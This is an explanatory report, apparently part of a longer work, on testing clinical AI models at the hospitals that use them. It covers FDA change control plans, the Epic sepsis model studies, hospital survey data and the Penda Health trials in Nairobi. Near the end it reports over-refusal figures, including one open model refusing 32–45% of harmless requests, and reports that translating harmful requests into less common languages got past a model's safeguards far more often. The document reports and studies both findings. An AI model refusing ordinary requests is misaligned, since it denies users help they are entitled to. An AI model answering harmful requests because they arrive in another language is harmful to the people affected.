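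1. **Trigger.** The manufacturer obtains enough new data on these patients. More generally, a plan can set a trigger such as a certain amount of data, a fixed date or a detected change in the data.
2. **Data.** The manufacturer retrains the model on the new data. The example does not specify who supplies it. Hospitals would presumably have to share records, but the plan cannot oblige them to.
3. **Test.** The manufacturer tests the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events, using the criteria in the protocol.
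4. **Decision.** If the new version passes, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it only at the sites it suits. If it fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release it. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.
5. **Notice.** The manufacturer updates the labelling to explain how the model now accounts for local experience and how common the condition is locally.

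In another version of the example, the manufacturer has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change.

These safeguards for the update are sensible, but they do not test whether the existing device was good enough for the hospital. If the new version fails, the hospital may keep the old one. A plan also does not require the manufacturer to look for hospitals where the device performs badly, unless the plan includes such monitoring.

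Small local samples are a problem here too. If a manufacturer tried a useless change at 40 hospitals, and each hospital's test had a 5% chance of passing it by luck, about two hospitals would receive the change. Pooling results across hospitals would make the test more precise but could hide harm at a single site.

FDA's general advice to test at sites that did not supply training data is also poorly suited to local adaptation. A version meant for one hospital needs to be tested on patients from that hospital whose data were not used in retraining, because data from other hospitals only show whether the change works elsewhere. The manufacturer would have to divide an already small sample between retraining and testing.

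### If the hospital changes the model itself

A plan covers changes made by the manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a cleared model, or uses its own code to recalibrate the model's probabilities, cannot assume the plan covers those changes.

A hospital that refits a model might need its own FDA authorisation, but the law is unsettled. FDA's regulations define a *remanufacturer* as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, and FDA applies manufacturers' rules to remanufacturers. The hospital could point to an exemption from registration for licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover a hospital group using an altered model at many sites.

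Moving an alert threshold within a range the manufacturer provides is ordinary use of the product. Replacing the model's weights is much harder to describe as ordinary use. Changing the model's output probabilities before doctors see them falls between the two, but it could affect treatment as much as retraining.

A hospital that changes the model may also take on more liability if a patient is harmed, and could lose the manufacturer's support under its contract. Safer options would be to ask the manufacturer for a local version, change how staff respond to each score, or stop using the model. A California county with a faulty pretrial tool has much the same options.

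Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. His proposal would not necessarily settle what changes a hospital may make to a model it has bought.

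### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers call this a possible missed opportunity. But FDA did not finalise its guidance on these plans until late 2024, so later devices may use them more often.

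The study of 2024 authorisations found plans in 28 of 168 device summaries (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 plans would date from 2023 and 2025 combined, which seems unlikely because the guidance was new in 2025. The studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

There seems to be no published count of how many plans allow local adaptation. It should be possible to make one, because Eglovitch reports that 90% of the 43 plans had a public list of modifications. Even if all 43 plans allowed local adaptation, they would cover only about one in 18 of the devices in that study.

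### The evidence behind clearances

Many devices have too little public evidence for a hospital to judge how well they would suit its patients. The best-known count of multi-site testing is old and covers devices that FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) found no public report of a multi-site evaluation for 93 of the 130 devices it examined.

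A larger and more recent study covered 903 devices, of which 505 (55.9%) had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance (Hayes, 2025, *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*). Those clinical studies did not necessarily cover several hospitals.

The summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 also leave out much of what a hospital would need:

| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share |
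|---|---|---|
| Sex, or race or ethnicity, of the people tested | 77 | 45.8% |
| Sex | 73 | 43.5% |
| Race or ethnicity | 26 | 15.5% |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 49 | 29.2% |

Reporting of race or ethnicity has improved from only 3.6% of 692 earlier devices. Some devices, such as those that sharpen images, may have no meaningful sensitivity to report. A manufacturer may also give FDA evidence that the public summary omits, but a hospital can't use that evidence to choose a product unless it has access to it.

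*Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (American Hospital Association, 2025) cites a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were associated with 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Recall figures probably miss many local failures, because a hospital that never compares predictions with outcomes has no evidence of failure to report.

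### Software that FDA does not review

Some software that helps doctors make decisions is exempt from FDA's device rules altogether. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA issued its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).
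- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The new guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. FDA does not define "clinically appropriate," according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

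Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure, smoking and laboratory results can be exempt from device regulation. Software that predicts an imminent event is a regulated device, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains. Urgency is a reasonable basis for closer review, but it does not indicate how well a model will transfer to a new population. Long-term cardiovascular scores can need large regional adjustments, as SCORE2 did. A doctor can read every input to such a model and still be unable to tell that its probabilities are wrong for local patients.

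### Monitoring after release

FDA can attach special controls, or extra requirements, to a type of device. It did so for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. The manufacturer must have a plan for managing the device's performance after release, according to *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, by FDA official Paulsen (2024). For models that update themselves, Paulsen suggests monitoring across several sites while allowing for local adaptations.

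In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI devices over their whole life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). *From Bench to Bedside* describes the draft's discussion of monitoring to detect changes in the data once a device is in use. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and FDA does not appear to have finalised it by early December.

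The agency is also still asking how to measure performance in real use, and sought public comments on this in September 2025. In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, it asked about monitoring after release, among other topics (FDA, 2026). It also withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

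### No general duty to revalidate locally

FDA's rules do not require local revalidation. A manufacturer with a change control plan must test the changes it makes under that plan, and a few types of device have monitoring requirements. Under these rules, a hospital can still start using a cleared model without testing it on its own patients, even if the manufacturer's evidence came from a very different population.

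FDA could probably narrow this gap without a new law. For a high-risk type of model, it could use special controls to require the manufacturer to offer each hospital a silent test against a stated criterion and to report the result. That would help hospitals that lack the staff to design a test, but the manufacturer would be checking its own product and would still need the hospital's data.

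## Hospitals: local testing of AI that others built

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them on their own patients, although no federal rule requires it. The best-documented case is a sepsis model from the medical records company Epic. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had evaluated it adequately.

### The first Epic sepsis model

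Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and Epic developed and checked it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

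At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight of them to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

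Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. A hospital that repeated Epic's test on its own patients might therefore have got a reassuring AUC without learning whether the alerts came early enough to help.

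Performance also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of that range, but the AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when researchers later ran the first version at four health systems under a single definition. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of nine hospitals in one network suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

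### Version 2, retrained at each site

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and can be retrained on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

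| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even after local retraining, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was less common there than at Oregon, so a smaller share of its alerts were correct.

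The last row matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count available, a situation in which version 2 is unreliable. At Michigan, 70% of patients with sepsis remained, and the model caught 60% of them, or about 42% of the original total. The equivalent figure at Emory was 54%.

The alerts also remain a burden on staff, who would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

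Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four sites, but the comparison may favour version 2. Its alerts were live while version 1 ran silently. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests this effect was small. Every site had retrained the model, so the study cannot show how well version 2 works without retraining, or how much of the improvement came from retraining.

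### What the rules require

The main rules and guidance in the United States and England do not explicitly require hospitals to measure a purchased model's performance on their own patients.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US non-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Hospitals that receive federal money | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination |
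| English clinical safety standard DCB0160 | NHS organisations that deploy health software | A documented assessment of hazards to patients |
| US transparency rule for health software (HTI-1) | Developers of certified records software | Information about each predictive tool, until 28 December 2026 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody | Advice on governance, checks for bias and monitoring |

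Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. A test on local patients would be good evidence of such efforts, but a hospital could also rely on the developer's documents or change how staff use the tool. The duty to identify tools may not cover a model that works badly for one ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input.

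An American court could read "reasonable efforts" as a duty to test, as Canada's Supreme Court read "all reasonable steps" in *Ewert*, but that is speculative.

The English standard, DCB0160, has legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. An NHS organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case for the software it deploys. A sepsis model that misses local cases is a hazard, so a careful safety officer might ask for a silent trial, but the standard does not set a sample size or a minimum AUC. Non-binding NHS advice to buyers of AI suggests asking whether a product's performance will hold for their own patients.

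The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask developers how they tested a tool, consider whether the tool suits the local population, and monitor it in use. The two bodies also announced plans for a voluntary certification. Following the guidance is not a condition of accreditation. If the Joint Commission made local testing an accreditation standard, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to do it.

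### The end of the federal model label

Since January 2025, developers of certified records software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as its intended use, its known risks and how it was validated. The health department calls these facts "source attributes", and the list also has entries for how valid and fair the tool is on local data. Users must be able to see a plain-language description directly or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage their tools' risks.

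*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule published in October by ONC, the health department's technology office, ends both requirements. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model labels. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed dropping them. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the non-discrimination rule.

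Clinicians may have ignored the labels, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. They could use a label to decide whether a developer's patients resembled their own, and later to compare the tool's results with what the developer had promised. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it in its contract, which will be easier for large health systems than for small hospitals. The change does not remove any duty to test, but it makes a good local test harder to design.

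### How many hospitals test

In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

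The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, summarised the second figure by saying that less than half of hospitals evaluated bias. That probably understates how many did any testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few.

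| Hospitals with predictive models that tested them locally | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| For bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| After launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| After launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

The well-known 44% figure therefore seems to be the share of hospitals that tested most of their models for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counts a hospital as evaluating its AI only if the hospital tested most or all of that AI. The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but those that tested did so more thoroughly.

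These figures probably still overstate how much local testing takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024. The question covered data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its parent had tested the model on patients in a city. It did not cover how many patients the test included, or whether the model had to reach any particular result. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

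Resources made a large difference. The next table shows the share of users in 2024 that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
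| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a hospital system mattered more than size, probably because one team can test a model for many hospitals. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test.

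However, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of system members. About 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used predictive models without reporting accuracy tests of most of them. A policy aimed only at independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals with untested models.

In the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, most often to write notes from recordings of appointments (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Fewer, 69%, used predictive AI. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested either kind, so the newest figures on local testing are from 2024 and cover only predictive models.

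### Replacing external validation with recurring local tests

In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues proposed replacing one-off external validation with *recurring local validation*. Each hospital would test a model before using it, then retest it regularly while it was in use. They borrowed the idea from software companies, which monitor machine-learning systems continuously after launch.

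The Epic results support the part of the proposal about testing at each site. Michigan could not tell from a good result at Emory which threshold to use or how many of its own alerts would be false. Repeating the test also makes sense because local conditions and the software both change.

Later tests are harder to interpret than the first because staff are by then acting on the alerts. The four hospital systems that tested version 2 depended on the alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently. A hospital in that position can still run a replacement model silently alongside the live one, much as these four ran the old version silently after switching to the new one.

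Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If each quarterly test has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that a sound model has failed, a hospital has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm each year. It would need a rule for when to act, such as only after two poor results in a row.

### Cost, staff and small samples

Many hospitals have little money for local testing. Advisory Board (2025) describes a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, in which large health systems had set aside a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. Four in five leaders said it was hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance.

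Small hospitals also have few outcomes to test a model against. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 eligible visits a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3%, the average in the version 2 study. It would see 33 cases a year. If the model flagged 20 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 44% to 75%. A quarterly test would include only about eight cases.

The local data are still useful. Across the four health systems, the AUC of version 2 averaged 0.87, with a standard deviation of about 0.046. A test with 33 cases would measure the AUC with a standard error of about 0.04. The weighting formula given earlier for hiring studies would therefore give the small hospital's own result about 56% of the weight in the combined estimate. If the hospital measured an AUC of 0.78, the combined estimate would be about 0.82. The outside evidence is precise about each of the four sites, but the AUC varies so much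 between them that this evidence predicts the AUC at a fifth site poorly.

That calculation is based on only four large health systems, and a rural hospital may resemble none of them. Still, it shows why replacing external validation with local testing would be a mistake for small hospitals. Without outside results, the hospital would have only its 33 cases.

### Sharing the work

Developers can supply the tools for local testing. Epic already lets hospitals retrain its sepsis model, and in 2024 it released open-source software for checking models on local records. Hospitals then don't have to write their own code, but the results still depend on how the software defines the outcome. Software that used Epic's original definition of sepsis could have reproduced Epic's flattering figures at every hospital that ran it. An outside body should choose the definition, or the hospital should at least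 be able to change it.

A shared testing service could do that. The version 2 study is a useful example, since all four health systems used the same definition of sepsis, analysed their own records and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A service could write the analysis once and send it to hundreds of hospitals. Each hospital would still need someone who could connect the analysis to local records and explain odd results. Hospitals in large health systems already have something like this, which may be why they test much more often.

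The Coalition for Health AI has also promoted a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test models for developers and hospitals. A laboratory with data from many places could find weak models before hospitals buy them. Hospitals would still need local tests, because a laboratory could not detect a fault in one hospital's data feed, such as the image-format problem in Toronto.

Regional validation is a compromise. Yale's health system compared six early-warning scores on the same records from seven of its hospitals, and Epic's tool did not do well, according to STAT News' *Yale tested 6 early-warning algorithms used by health systems* (2024). Such a comparison helps a buyer more than a test of one product because it shows whether a better one is available. But a regional average can hide poor performance at one hospital. Emory's AUC of 0.90 combines six academic and community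 hospitals, and the model could be much weaker at one of them. A regional service should therefore report each hospital's result separately, even if the margin of error is wide.

Local testing also requires money. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI. It would make sense to spend some of that money on testing, since funding only adoption would put more untested models into use.

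### What hospitals do with the results

Local tests have sometimes led to repairs, as in the Toronto kidney trial and the London breast screening trial. Both were research projects with specialists available, and it is unclear how often an ordinary hospital makes such repairs. The 2023 and 2024 surveys covered whether hospitals had tested their models but not what they did when one failed.

The Epic model's history is less encouraging. Michigan published the model's poor results in 2021, yet it was still using the first version to alert staff when it switched to version 2 in late 2024. It may have changed how staff used the alerts, or judged a weak model better than none. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version three years after Epic released its replacement.

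The published tests may have had more effect on Epic. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the method, including its use of antibiotic orders as an input and its poor performance in new hospitals. If the criticism prompted those changes, a test at one hospital helped patients at hundreds of others. That is a good argument for publishing local results, which none of the rules above requires.

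It is less clear whether local testing improves patients' health. The version 2 study did not measure the model's effect on deaths. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, which Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues published in 2022, patients got antibiotics sooner when emergency doctors and pharmacists received sepsis alerts. This suggests that even the first version could help if the right staff responded to it, but the trial did not measure the value of validating the alerts. Researchers could measure that by randomly assigning hospitals to test a model locally before launch or to start using it straight away, but nobody seems to have run such a trial.

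## What local testing means for a frontier model

The reason for testing a model locally still applies to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but much of the method has to change. A sepsis model gives each patient a score, which a hospital can later check against one outcome. A frontier model might summarise a contract and then answer a nurse's question about malaria, so the hospital can't check all its responses against one outcome.

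### What the target population includes

Measures such as the AUC and the calibration slope need a score or probability for each case and a yes-or-no outcome. They still work if a deployer uses a frontier model for a narrow task, such as flagging suspicious insurance claims. For free-text answers, the deployer has to decide what counts as a serious error and measure how often one occurs.

Unlike the Dutch heart-valve hospitals, the deployer also cannot check how closely its users resemble the people in the training data, because it does not know what the developer trained the model on.

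The target population for a frontier model includes the users and their languages, the tasks they bring, the documents the model reads, the tools connected to it, and the staff who act on its answers. Two clinics with identical patients can get different error rates from the same model if one connects it to an outdated list of medicines.

A model's overall error rate also depends on the mix of uses. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 1% of English answers and 5% of Yoruba answers. The overall rate is 1.4% for a deployer with 10% of its requests in Yoruba and 3.4% for one with 60%, so a published average might not match either deployer's rate.

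### Gaps between languages

The best models now do almost as well in many languages as in English, but smaller ones often do not. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compares its models' scores on a translated general-knowledge test with their own English scores. The table shows Anthropic's largest and smallest current models.

| Score as a share of the model's English score | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
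|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

Relative scores can make a gap look small. If a model answered 90% of questions correctly in English, a relative score of 87% in Yoruba would mean it answered 78% correctly, so its errors would more than double. A deployer that chooses the smaller model to save money therefore has more reason to test it locally. Anthropic advises customers to test any language they plan to use.

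Safety gaps between languages have also narrowed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023, translating harmful requests into less common languages raised their success rate against one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. The larger set appears to include the English prompts. If so, Gemini averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

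Older and smaller models show larger gaps, though some of the tests are tiny. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. It used 14 prompts, so each accounts for seven percentage points. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, on 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 across the other five languages, or 9.3% of its answers in them. The combined difference is too large to be chance, but the five unsafe answers in Tagalog would not be convincing on their own.

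A model can also look safe because it does not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Aya 101 gave far fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but it understood little Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was almost the same in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin as in English.

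A model may give few harmful answers only because it refuses too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests, while Qwen3.5-27B refused less often and was still hard to misuse on one of the tests. A local test should include ordinary requests that resemble harmful ones and check whether the model understood them.

### A translated test is not a local test

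In one of the broadest comparisons, government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

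On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and within about 10 to 15% of it. But results on privacy were worse in English than in other languages, and on attempts to bypass safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. These models are now old, and the institutes tested each language in a single run, so the exercise is more useful for its methods than for its acceptance rates.

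One lesson was that translating a prompt does not adapt it to local conditions. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violation asked about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request would not have been wrong there.

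*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of language and setting by testing the same harmful requests in English and Korean, set in either the United States or South Korea. Models generally gave less harmful responses in Korean, but for some models, setting the request in South Korea partly offset this effect. A translated American test would have missed that. On other Korean benchmarks, local content made models easier to misuse, so a deployer cannot assume local content will make a model either safer or less safe.

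### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

The fullest account of local adaptation and testing comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which checks them for mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study of the tool by Penda and OpenAI.

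Penda wrote a standing set of instructions for the model instead of retraining it. The instructions contain facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of Kenyan guidelines and example cases. The model answers with green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

Trying the tool in the clinics exposed problems that no general benchmark would have found. Red warnings appeared too often because clinicians recorded shorter histories than the model required, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests the clinics did not have. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers arrived too late to be useful, so engineers had to cut the average wait to below three seconds.

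Penda's quality team had audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. One lacked enough information, and none of the other 99 contained unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) report that a physician panel then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). The final notes included 67 of the harmful recommendations. The panel also judged that 99% of the tool's guidance followed local guidelines, so a test of guideline compliance alone would have missed most of the harmful advice.

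If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would find no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers may have applied different standards, or the tool or its cases may have changed. A larger audit by the same team might have been just as reassuring.

In the main study, from January to April 2025, Penda gave a new version of the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. The two groups had 39,579 visits in total (the study's abstract says 39,849, which looks like a misprint). A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

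| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction afterwards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Much of the improvement probably came from the staff. After the first month, Penda coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, so coaching does not explain the whole change. A test of the model's answers alone would have missed both effects.

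The physicians rated the notes rather than the consultations, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the notes more than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* praises the study's real-world design but warns that unusually high error rates among clinicians and a non-standard measure may have inflated the benefit. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

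### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days to see whether treatment failed (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

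Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure, although a modest reduction is possible. Expert reviewers found that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans improved with the tool.

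Those experts also graded 1,000 outputs with red warnings. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients. Few deployers could run such a trial before adopting a model. Most will have to grade the model's answers instead, even though better notes did not measurably improve patients' health in Nairobi.

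### Building a test from local cases

A deployer with past requests can draw a random sample of them, remove personal details and run them with the instructions, documents and tools the live system will use. If it has no past requests, its future users can write some. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda on their phones, and nurses accepted 5,609 of them (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*).

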